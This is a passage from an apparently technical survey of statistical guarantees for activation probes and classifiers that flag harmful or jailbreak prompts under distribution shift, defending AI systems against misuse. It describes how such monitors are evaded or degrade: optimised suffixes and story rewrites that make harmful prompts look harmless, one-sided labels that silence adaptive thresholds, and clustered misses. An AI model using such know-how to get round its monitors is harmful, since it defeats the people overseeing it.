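A probe operator has to estimate the weights from unlabelled prompts, usually by training a second classifier to tell calibration activations from deployment activations. An activation that the classifier rates twice as likely to come from deployment as from calibration gets a weight of 2. This method in effect assumes covariate shift, because the ratio for all prompts is proportional to the ratio for harmless prompts only if every input keeps its label.

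As with estimates of the discrepancy, the second classifier can overfit in thousands of dimensions. It can perfectly separate a few hundred prompts from each source even if both sources have the same distribution. It then gives every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of coming from the deployment traffic, so all the weights fall towards zero.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) observed this collapse in three of four text classifiers that detect harmful prompts. The classifiers are not activation probes, but Leong estimated the weights from their internal activations, which have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. Leong used 300 calibration prompts and kept every weight between 0.1 and 10. For the three classifiers, nearly all the weights ended up at 0.1 under each of three kinds of shift. Equal weights have the same effect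 as no weights. They also give an effective sample size of 300, the highest possible value, so a team that checked only this number would think the method was working.

Leong then reduced the activations to their 32 main directions of variation. The target for coverage (the share of cases in which the method did not rule out the true label) was 90%. On a collection of public jailbreak prompts, the reduction raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. When Leong kept 128 directions instead, the weights for both classifiers collapsed again.

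This recovery is encouraging but only empirical. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the shifted prompts were all harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs and the theorem does not apply. Leong measured the recovery on only one kind of shift. For Llama Guard 3, the effective sample size fell to about 20, whereas a conformal limit of 1% on false positives needs at least 99 calibration prompts even with equal weights. The reduction to 32 numbers also requires a stronger assumption, that prompts with the same 32 numbers have the same mix of labels and scores before and after the shift. This assumption could fail because the probe may use information that those numbers leave out.

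Weights cannot help if the scores change while the inputs stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), language models answered questions after other models had answered. When the others all agreed on a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. The questions had not changed, so every weight would have been 1.

### Testing continuously for a change

A team could compare each week's scores with a reference sample and raise a warning if they differ significantly. But false warnings accumulate over repeated tests, just as false alarms do over the steps of a task. A betting test avoids this problem.

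Suppose a probe normally raises an alarm on 1% of prompts. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that alarms have become more common. After prompt t, the gambler's wealth is

W_t = W_{t−1} × [1 + λ_t(T_t − μ₀)],

where T_t is 1 if the prompt raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, μ₀ is the normal rate of 0.01, and λ_t is a stake that the gambler chooses before seeing prompt t. With a stake of 2, an alarm multiplies the wealth by 2.98 and a silent prompt multiplies it by 0.98. At the normal rate the average factor is 0.01 × 2.98 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1, so the game is fair.

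A gambler who starts a fair game with wealth 1, and whose wealth never becomes negative, has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α (Ville's inequality). To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. Stopping cannot make a fair game profitable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the probability of reaching 1/α were above α, the expected final wealth would be more than α × 1/α = 1. A team that raises a warning when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the test runs.

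If the alarm rate rises to 3%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 230 prompts. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, this takes about 2,700 prompts even with the best stake.

#### Leong's detection results

Leong's main experiment used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference sample. Ville's inequality does not apply to this test, so Leong set its threshold using 50 streams without a shift. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted source, such as jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests.

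In 86.8% of 800 runs, the test raised a warning after the shift and no warning on a matching stream that had no shift. The other runs all had a false warning, either before the shift or on the matching stream. The average delay with the shorter window was 39.7 prompts. Depending on the classifier, between 2% and 9.5% of the streams without a shift set off a warning.

The betting test detected the shift in all 120 shifted streams that Leong tried and gave no false warnings on 40 unshifted ones. The KS test was somewhat faster when Leong gave it the same reference data, with an average delay of 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for the betting test. The betting test's guarantee requires the true value of μ₀, which Leong had to estimate. In a simulation, estimating it from 500 scores raised the false-warning rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%.

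These shifts were much easier to detect than most real ones, because nearly all the traffic switched from harmless to harmful at once. In a simulation of diluted attacks, the KS test detected harmful prompts in at least 80% of streams only once they made up 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, a test that accumulates small deviations, could detect a share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts.

Varied but harmless prompts also set off warnings. To imitate production traffic, Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including chat, code and creative writing. On this mixture, the KS test's false-warning rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% for the one classifier tested. Setting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Live traffic changes from week to week, so the team running the monitor would probably have to keep resetting the threshold.

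#### What the scores cannot reveal

The distribution of scores can change while the miss rate stays the same, and vice versa. For example, if twice as many people start sending the same kinds of attack, the distribution changes but the miss rate does not.

In the opposite case, suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the false-positive rate is 1%, and the miss rate jumps from 10% to 90%. The share of all prompts that raise an alarm falls only from 1.09% to 1.01%. Even with the best stake and a perfectly known normal alarm rate, a betting test on alarms needs about 100,000 prompts to detect this drop. By then the probe has missed about 90 of 100 harmful prompts. The team could also mistake the drop for a decline in attacks. If attacks doubled as the detection rate halved, the share of alarms would hardly change.

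Leong's study used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to make one classifier score them as safe. Most of them scored like ordinary harmless prompts, and the KS test failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The runs all reused the same prompts, so the 38 failures are far from independent, and the software had cut the suffix off four of the prompts. In general, though, an attack that gets past a classifier by looking harmless also looks harmless to a test that uses only the classifier's scores.

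#### Testing the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning should respond to an increase in errors and ignore harmless changes. Their method computes an upper bound U on the original error rate and keeps updating a lower bound L_t on the average error rate in deployment. It raises a warning when

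L_t > U + tolerance.

If U fails with probability at most δ_S, and the probability that at least one of the lower bounds fails is at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false warning is at most δ_S + δ_T. This holds however the deployment distribution drifts, as long as the cases are independent.

The average goes back to the start of deployment, so a long good record delays the warning. If the error rate is 2% for 10,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 20%, the average takes about 3,850 more cases to exceed 7%. The team can start new tests at regular intervals, but it must either divide δ_T among them or accept a guarantee about the average time between false warnings.

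Labeling takes more work. The team can find false positives by reviewing alarms, but to find misses it again has to search the prompts that raised no alarm.

Adding labels from another model can make the warning come slightly sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average error using a labelling model, then corrects the estimate with a few true labels. The correction removes the labelling model's bias, so the guarantee does not depend on that model's accuracy. In a test on a question-answering model, with one true label and 15 synthetic labels per step, the average error rate passed its limit at step 280. The warning came at about step 500, compared with step 530 using the true labels alone. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false warning, and allowing a smaller chance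 would lengthen the delay.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that needs no true labels in deployment, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about how well a model can estimate the errors. Zhang and colleagues consider such assumptions difficult to validate. For a probe, the estimator would have to recognise attacks that the probe misses, which is the team's original problem.

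### Moving the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do not try to measure the shift. They let the method correct itself after every outcome. Let α be the target error rate and α_t the working target that sets the threshold at step t. Let err_t be 1 if the method made an error at that step and 0 otherwise. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

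where γ is a small step size, 0.005 in their experiments. An error makes the method more cautious, and each correct decision relaxes it slightly.

For any sequence of data at all, the observed error rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

The guarantee holds because the working target α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When α_t is below 0, the method chooses a threshold that makes an error impossible, so α_t must rise. When α_t is above 1, the method chooses a threshold that makes an error certain, so α_t must fall. The net change in α_t is γ times the difference between the number of errors allowed and the number made, so that difference is bounded too.

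With a target of 1% false positives and γ = 0.005, the bound is 199/T. After 20,000 harmless prompts, the observed false-positive rate is within one percentage point of the target. For a target miss rate of 10%, the bound is 181/T, so guaranteeing a rate within five points of the target takes 3,620 labeled harmful prompts.

#### Why the labels must be prompt and complete

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, where the correct answer is known the next day without human labeling. Prediction intervals meant to be right 90% of the time stayed close to that rate over periods of about two years, including the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed version strayed far from it on several stocks. A misuse monitor has to wait for reviewers to label prompts, so if labeling takes two weeks, the threshold responds to traffic from two weeks ago.

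Incomplete labels are worse than late ones. Suppose a team uses this method to control the miss rate but learns which prompts were harmful only among those that raised an alarm. Its records then contain only harmful prompts that the monitor caught, so err_t is always 0. With a target of 10%, each catch raises the working target by 0.05 percentage points. After 1,800 catches the working target reaches 100%, and the monitor stops raising alarms.

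Labeling every prompt in a random sample of the traffic would prevent this, but the sample would contain very few harmful prompts. For this reason, *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a method that doesn't use labels. In its comparison on safety prompts, the method of Gibbs and Candès received the true label after every prediction, which would not be possible for a deployed monitor.

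#### How errors can cluster

The guarantee applies to the average miss rate over the whole stream, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. Suppose the monitor has complete labels, a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, and that 1,800 blatant attacks arrive first. The monitor catches all of them, and its working target climbs from 10% to 100%. When 200 subtler attacks follow, each miss lowers the working target by 0.45 percentage points. Returning it to 10% takes 200 misses, so the monitor can miss every one of the subtler attacks. If it does, the overall miss rate is 200 out of 2,000, which is exactly the 10% target.

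A larger step size shortens the recovery but makes the threshold less stable. With γ = 0.05, the same pattern takes only 180 catches and 20 misses, so the bursts of misses are shorter but can come ten times as often.

The method can also miss its target over a limited period. In Kotte's tests, a fixed threshold exceeded the error limit in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets, and so did the adaptive method at every step size tried. A sequential monitor with complete labels certified none of the 16 transfers, which at least avoided false assurance.

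### Declining to judge unfamiliar inputs

Unlabelled prompts cannot show whether a new kind of input is harmful, but they can show that it is new. A monitor that may decline to judge can use this. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turn the idea into a guarantee for arbitrary test inputs. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from deployment:

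1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the deployment inputs.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the deployment inputs.

Suppose some classifier f in the class is always right and h fits the training examples perfectly. Then f agrees with h on those examples. If the accepted inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, f would be an eligible classifier in step 2 and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject a fresh example from P.

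With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of deployment inputs that the algorithm accepts and gets wrong is at most 2ε\*, and the share of normal inputs it rejects is at most ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8D ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

and D is the VC dimension. For a linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations, D = 4,097. The table gives the bounds at 95% confidence, along with those for a probe restricted to 20 coordinates that the team chose in advance (D = 21).

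| Labelled examples, and as many unlabelled | Full probe: normal inputs rejected | Full probe: accepted errors | 20 coordinates: normal inputs rejected | 20 coordinates: accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | vacuous | vacuous | 14% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 69% | vacuous | 5% | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 23% | 47% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The team needs about 1.1 billion labelled examples, and as many unlabelled ones, to bring the full probe's bound on accepted errors down to 5%. A better proof could improve the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes the sum of errors and rejections must be at least on the order of √(D/n).

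The algorithm itself also fails on small samples. With 2,000 labelled training activations and 2,000 unlabelled deployment activations in general position, some linear probe agrees with h on all the training activations and disagrees with it on all the deployment activations. Rejectron would therefore reject the whole deployment batch in the first round, even if the traffic had not changed.

A companion theorem covers an attacker who sees h and chooses every input in the batch. With a million labelled examples and a batch of a million, the full probe accepts and misjudges at most 41% of the batch and rejects at most 41% of normal inputs. This is possible because the algorithm decides what to reject only after seeing the batch. The guarantee therefore suits a daily review of stored conversations better than a monitor that must block a reply immediately.

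#### The assumptions behind rejection

The theorems assume realizability, meaning that some linear probe correctly labels every input in both distributions. A probe that averages over all tokens is unlikely to meet this condition if the traffic includes short attacks in long prompts. If the best probe has error rate η on both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. Ignoring the constant, that is 10% for η = 1%.

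The error bound also applies only to overall risk, so it does not usefully limit the miss rate when harmful prompts are rare. The team cannot apply the theorem to harmful prompts alone because it does not know which unlabelled prompts are harmful.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the algorithm reject a whole set of deployment inputs at once. If it accepts the set, its classifier must have a low error rate on the distribution the set came from. If that distribution is the same as the training distribution, it must accept with high probability. Nothing else limits how often it rejects, so an algorithm that rejects whenever it detects any difference from the training distribution still satisfies the definition.

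For linear classifiers through the origin, the training data determine the correct direction up to a small angle. Only inputs close to the boundary can change sides when the direction turns by that angle, so the algorithm checks whether many deployment inputs lie that close. If few do, every plausible direction classifies the deployment inputs nearly the same way, and the algorithm accepts.

The efficient versions require the training distribution to have a particular shape. For linear classifiers through the origin, it must be log-concave (a family that includes the normal distribution) and have the same spread in every direction. For linear classifiers with a constant term, it must be standard normal, and the running time grows as d to a power of order ln(1/ε). If the unstated constant in that power were 1, a 4,096-dimensional probe with an error limit of 5% would need about 70 billion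 steps. Rescaling activations can equalise their spread, but it does not make them normally distributed.

When no classifier is perfect, the error guarantee includes a multiple of λ, which also appears in the discrepancy bound and can't be measured. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

#### The review load

A rejected prompt still needs a decision from a second check, perhaps a language-model monitor or a person. Suppose 10% of the traffic is of a new kind and the probe rejects all of it, along with 5% of the rest. Then 14.5% of all prompts go to the second check. If that check is a language model, it uses far more compute than the probe, so the combined system uses about 14.5% of the compute needed to run the language model on every prompt. At a million prompts a day, human reviewers would have 145,000 to read.

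Good rejection rules reduce this load only up to a point. Gemini's windowed probe missed about 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories. By Kotte's formula, lowering the miss rate among accepted story attacks to 10% requires sending at least 36% of all story attacks to the second check, even if the rule rejects only attacks the probe missed. A real rule would also send many harmless stories. The second check may also be unreliable on the same inputs, as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash was on these stories.

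## What does a margin promise against perturbed inputs?

A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs still has to judge familiar ones, which an attacker can change slightly. A margin gives some protection against this. If a harmful prompt scores well above the threshold, a small enough change in its activation cannot bring the score below it, and for a linear probe the limit can be calculated exactly. But attackers change the text, and a small change there can cause a large change in the activation.

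### The worst small move

Let m be an example's margin, here the distance of its score from the threshold on the correct side. Suppose its activation can move from h to h + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε. The move changes the score by w·δ. By definition, the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all moves of size 1. A move of size ε can therefore reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖\*, and some move reduces it by exactly that much:

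worst-case margin = m − ε‖w‖\*.

If ε limits the Euclidean length of the move, ‖w‖\* is the length of w, and the worst move goes straight towards the decision boundary. If ε limits each coordinate separately, ‖w‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst move shifts every coordinate by ε in whichever direction reduces the margin.

The certified radius is the ε at which the worst-case margin reaches zero, m/‖w‖\*, so no smaller perturbation can change the probe's classification. As before, suppose the activations have Euclidean length 64 with coordinates of size about 1, the weight vector has length 1, and a harmful prompt has a relative margin of 0.1. The prompt then scores 6.4 above the threshold, and its Euclidean radius is 6.4. If all 4,096 weights are equally large, each has absolute value 1/64 and these values sum to 64, so the coordinate-wise radius is only 0.1. A probe that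 used 16 coordinates with weights of 1/4 would have a coordinate-wise radius of 1.6 at the same margin.

This certificate involves no sample or probability. But as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, it shows that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If the probe misses a harmful prompt by a wide margin, that prompt also has a certified radius, and the probe misses every input within it.

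### Error rates under attack

A radius describes one activation, but an operator wants to know how often an attacker with a budget of ε would succeed on future prompts. Robust risk measures this as the probability that a random example has at least one perturbation within that budget that makes the probe wrong.

Bounding a linear probe's robust miss rate with held-out data takes almost no extra work. Finding the worst perturbation is computationally hard for a deep network, but for a linear probe the team can account for it by subtracting ε‖w‖\* from each score. Suppose a team fixes the probe and ε, then tests 1,000 harmful prompts. The probe misses 20 and catches another 60 by less than ε‖w‖\*. The ordinary miss rate is at most 2.9% at 95% confidence. For the robust miss rate, the team counts all 80 as misses, and the exact binomial bound is 9.6%.

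An attack succeeds only if the probe was already wrong or the activation lay within reach of the boundary. The robust risk is therefore at most the ordinary risk plus the share of activations within reach, and that share can be estimated without labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar split to show that the extra data for robust learning can be unlabelled. Unlabelled data helps less with the miss rate, because estimating it still requires prompts known to be harmful.

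#### Bounds from training data

If the team has only its training data, it can use a robust version of the margin bound:

robust risk ≤ empirical loss on worst-case margins + (2/ρ) × adversarial complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The adversarial complexity measures how well the probes' worst-case margins can fit random signs. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, bounded it for coordinate-wise moves, and Awasthi and colleagues extended the result to moves measured in any r-norm. (The 2-norm is Euclidean length, the 1-norm is the sum of absolute values, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute value.) If the p-norm of the weights is at most W, then

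adversarial complexity ≤ ordinary complexity + (εW/(2√n)) × max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)).

The extra term comes from the penalty ε‖w‖\* in the worst-case margin. In the complexity, random signs multiply this penalty as well as the scores, and the average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n. The final factor is the largest dual norm that a probe with W = 1 can have. With W = 1, ε = 0.1, n = 10,000 and d = 4,096, the extra term is:

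| Limit on the move | Limit on the weights | Final factor | Extra complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Each coordinate | Euclidean length | 64 | 0.032 |
| Each coordinate | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 0.0005 |

For activations of length 64 and weights limited by Euclidean length, the ordinary complexity is at most 0.64, so even the increase of 0.032 is only 5% of that maximum. At ρ = 6.4, this increase adds one percentage point to the bound on robust risk.

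The larger increase is in the empirical loss. If the probe's weights all have the same magnitude, a coordinate-wise budget of 0.1 subtracts 6.4 from every margin. A training example with a margin of exactly 6.4, which previously had no loss, now counts as a full error. To keep the old bound, apart from that extra point, the probe needs a relative margin of 0.2 instead of 0.1 on its training examples, and many probes will not have a margin that large.

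A better proof would not remove the factor of 64. Awasthi and colleagues show that the adversarial complexity in this case is at least 0.023 whatever the activations are, and Yin and colleagues find that some growth with dimension is unavoidable unless the sum of the weights' absolute values is limited. Both papers therefore recommend limiting that sum to protect against coordinate-wise perturbations.

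*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) adds that the best choice also depends on the data, because W may have to be much larger in one norm than in the other. Suppose ε = 0.1, the correct direction has 20 non-zero weights, each of size 1, and all 4,096 coordinates of the activations have size 1. Limiting the sum then makes the paper's complexity term about 3.6 times smaller. If instead the direction uses every coordinate and each activation has only 20 non-zero ones, limiting the sum makes the term about 26 times larger.

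A team may also make this choice without noticing. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that on separable data, robust training by gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, even without an explicit penalty on the weights. When the right direction is sparse and the attack is coordinate-wise, that solution generalises worse than the alternatives.

### Whether robustness takes more data

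Bounds based on VC dimension hardly change for linear probes when an attacker can perturb the inputs. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) give each classifier a third output, "always wrong", for inputs that an attacker could push across the boundary, and then count labellings as usual. For linear classifiers and any norm-bounded attack, the VC dimension stays at d + 1, or 4,097 for the probe considered here. If the attacker can move inputs without limit in k directions, the dimension falls by k, because only probes that ignore those directions can ever be right. For other classes of classifier, the dimension can rise or fall by any amount.

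*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) seems to find the opposite. It studies two classes of normally distributed inputs whose means are opposite vectors of length √d, so the signal in each coordinate is about 1. The noise in each coordinate can be of order d^(1/4), or about 8 in 4,096 dimensions. One labelled example is still enough for an error rate of at most 1%, because the weak signals in thousands of coordinates add up. Robustness to changes of up to ε in each coordinate takes on the order of ε²√d examples, and no learning algorithm can reduce that number by more than a logarithmic factor.

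The formula for the worst-case margin shows why. A direction estimated from one example is right on average across its weights, but each weight is mostly noise. That noise largely cancels when the probe scores an ordinary input, but an attacker who shifts every coordinate can exploit all of it, because ‖w‖\* adds up the weights' absolute values. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the number of examples needed grows with ε² and with the square of the noise, which is √d.

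The two results are compatible because they concern different distributions. The VC dimension describes the hardest distribution, on which ordinary learning already takes a number of examples proportional to d. Schmidt and colleagues chose an easy distribution and showed that it becomes harder to learn under attack. A probe that learns a concept from a few dozen examples may also have a distribution that is easy only without an attack, and its good test accuracy would then be no evidence of robustness.

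They also give a case where the classifier's linear form is the problem. When every coordinate is +1 or −1 before the attack, linear classifiers need on the order of ε²d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 needs only one example. Language-model activations are not binary, so this rounding probably doesn't transfer to them.

For some classes, no amount of data is enough to learn a robust classifier if the learner has to return a member of the class. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs such a class with VC dimension at most 1. In the basic form of the construction, every classifier labels the original points correctly, but each has its own set of nearby points that only it gets wrong. From a training sample, the learner can tell which classifiers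 are vulnerable near the sampled points but not which are vulnerable elsewhere, so whichever classifier it picks may be vulnerable almost everywhere else. A rule that always answers "positive" would be right everywhere, but it isn't in the class.

They also prove that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable if the learner may return a predictor from outside the class, though this sometimes requires a number of examples exponential in the dimension. A result by Cullina and colleagues implies that linear probes do not need such a predictor when a norm limits the attack. The result assumes that the set of possible moves is convex, symmetric and the same for every activation. Nobody has shown that the moves produced by rewriting a prompt satisfy that assumption. Without it, a team might have to consider something like a vote among several probes.

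### What a typo does to an activation

All these theorems let the attacker choose the activation. A real attacker chooses text, and the model turns it into an activation. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how far ordinary typing errors move activations in three models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The edits hardly changed an activation's length but rotated it, and for an activation of length R a rotation by the angle θ is a move of length

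2R sin(θ/2).

The table below shows the moves that the measured rotations produce when R = 64, for comparison with the certified radius of 6.4 in the earlier example. All rows except the first are for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change | Where the activation is read | Rotation | Length of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key pressed | at the edited token | 43–56° | 47–60 |
| Question mark typed as a slash | 1 token later | 26.4° | 29 |
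| Question mark typed as a full stop | 1 token later | 7.9° | 8.8 |
| Neighbouring key pressed | 10 tokens later | 4.7° | 5.2 |
| Space left out | 10 tokens later | 3.4° | 3.8 |
| A different prompt altogether | end of the user's message | 34.6° | 38 |

A single-key typo moves the activation at the edited token by seven to nine times the certified radius. This is more than the typical distance between the final activations of two unrelated prompts. A ball large enough to cover typos would therefore also contain activations for many unrelated inputs, and no useful probe could classify them all the same way.

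Even so, a typo does not usually change the verdict. In 4,096 dimensions, a move of length 47 in a random direction changes the score by only about 47/64 = 0.7, against a margin of 6.4. The certificate allows for the worst case, a move straight toward the decision boundary, and few typos move the activation that way.

David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message, then put an average of 3.3 character errors into each test prompt, most of them near the end. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. A new threshold could not restore the original detection and false-positive rates, because harmful prompts moved towards the threshold more than harmless ones did.

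About ten tokens after a typo, its effect is below 15% of its original size, which suggests reading the activation somewhere else. The researchers appended a short fixed text after the user's message, on a separate branch that did not affect the model's reply. Reading the probe there reduced the loss of detection from 12 points to 0.6. Training on prompts with typos left a loss of 3.7 points. Averaging the last 16 activations left 0.9, but this design lost 4.5 points when every second word contained a typo, and a small neural network that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8. Unfamiliar datasets were a bigger problem than typos. Holding out one of the 29 source datasets at a time reduced AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design, even without typos.

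### Which perturbations a certificate can cover

A team can get a guarantee against random typos without worst-case theory by adding typos to the test prompts the way users make them. The binomial bound then applies to the result. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random, meaning-preserving edits shift a model's outputs systematically as well as scattering them. Correcting for the average shift let its method certify a distance from the decision boundary for a larger share of examples.

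A team can also test for worst-case typos exhaustively if there are few of them. A prompt with 100 letters, each with about five neighbouring keys, has about 500 versions with one wrong key, and the team can run them all to see whether any evades the probe. There are about 124,000 versions with two wrong keys and 20 million with three. Paraphrases can't all be listed, so they can't be tested this way.

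For richer perturbations, we don't know which activations harmful prompts can reach. A ball around one harmful activation contains many points that no text produces, so a probe may fail certification because of activations that cannot occur. The ball also leaves out translations and paraphrases that an attacker would use. A chapter of *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) studies learning when the set of perturbations is unknown and the learner has access only to an attack procedure. Without a description of that set, a guarantee can be no broader than the attacks the procedure finds.

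The theorems also restrict which inputs an attacker can start from. In the setting of Yin and colleagues, the attacker sees the trained classifier and chooses the worst perturbation, but the original example is drawn from the same distribution as the training data. This setting doesn't cover someone who writes a new kind of request from scratch or starts from a prompt that once got past the classifier, however small ε is.

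### Carrying the radius back to the input

Two methods are meant to turn a certificate for activations into one for inputs. One bounds how much the model can amplify a change, and the other adds noise to the input.

#### Lipschitz bounds

A function has a Lipschitz bound L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. If the part of the model below the probe has such a bound, the certified radius for the model's input is m/(L‖w‖). With L = 10, the radius of 6.4 in activation space becomes 0.64 in the space of token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

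The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the layers' bounds, but the product can be huge. A hundred layers with a bound of 2 each give about 10³⁰. Standard attention has no finite bound because it multiplies the input by itself, so its sensitivity grows with the input. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture and constrained the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21% of tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which makes any certified radius effectively zero.

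The true sensitivity is surely far lower. On one batch of text, the largest entry in that model's activations was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a certificate can rely only on a proven bound, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. The method also requires training the language model specially, so it cannot help a probe on an existing model. Even a good bound would not cover typos, because replacing one token with another is not a small move in embedding space.

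#### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, need no knowledge of the model's inner workings. Their method classifies many copies of an input, each with fresh normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and returns the majority verdict. If a noisy copy gets that verdict with probability p, no move shorter than

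σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For p = 99% the radius is 2.33σ. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.

Adding noise to the activations that a linear probe reads would not enlarge the guaranteed radius. The noise changes the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the verdict stays the same with probability p = Φ(m/(σ‖w‖)). Substituting p into the smoothing radius σΦ⁻¹(p) gives m/‖w‖, the radius that the margin already guarantees without noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear classifier leaves it unchanged.

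A guarantee about text requires adding the noise before the language model, which creates two problems. The first is the amount of computation. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes how, in practice, one estimates p from a sample of noisy copies and uses its exact binomial lower bound. If 1,000 copies all agree, the radius at 95% confidence is 2.75σ, and if 100,000 all agree, it is still only 4.01σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input. Each copy needs a full pass through the language model, so smoothing would cancel the probe's advantage of using little computation.

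The other problem is that tokens are discrete, so adding Gaussian noise to them has no clear meaning, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, instead alters random characters in the prompt and aggregates the model's responses to the altered copies. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds. For the attacks it examined, success rates fell exponentially as more characters were altered, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. It instead assumes that an attack fails with at least some stated probability, which a team can estimate from known attacks. The guarantee then covers attacks that behave like the known ones, but may not cover a harmful request written in ordinary words, which doesn't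 depend on an exact string of characters.

### Certifying regions of harmful meaning

A ball around a single prompt has no clear meaning in text. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead use many harmful prompts to define regions of activation space, then check whether a classifier would flag every point in them. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to detect toxic text. These classifiers are whole fine-tuned models rather than probes on a frozen model, but each ends by computing a linear score from one activation, so the same mathematics applies.

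They ran 10,000 harmful statements from the ToxiGen dataset through each classifier and collected the final activations. To build a region, they rotated the coordinate axes to follow the main directions of variation and took the smallest box containing all the points. In a second version, they clustered the activations and drew a box around each cluster.

Finding the worst point of a box takes no search. The score is a sum with one term per coordinate, and within a box each coordinate can vary independently of the others. The lowest score therefore takes the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative:

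lowest score = b + sum over i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of coordinate i. This is the worst-case margin again, with a separate ε for each coordinate: the score at the centre of the box, minus the sum of each absolute weight times half the box's width. If this one corner is above the threshold, so is the whole box.

Every box configuration failed, for all three classifiers, with one box or several, and at both thresholds tested. The usual threshold balanced the two kinds of error, and the cautious one was the lowest score among 100 harmful test prompts. (For Llama, the two were the same.)

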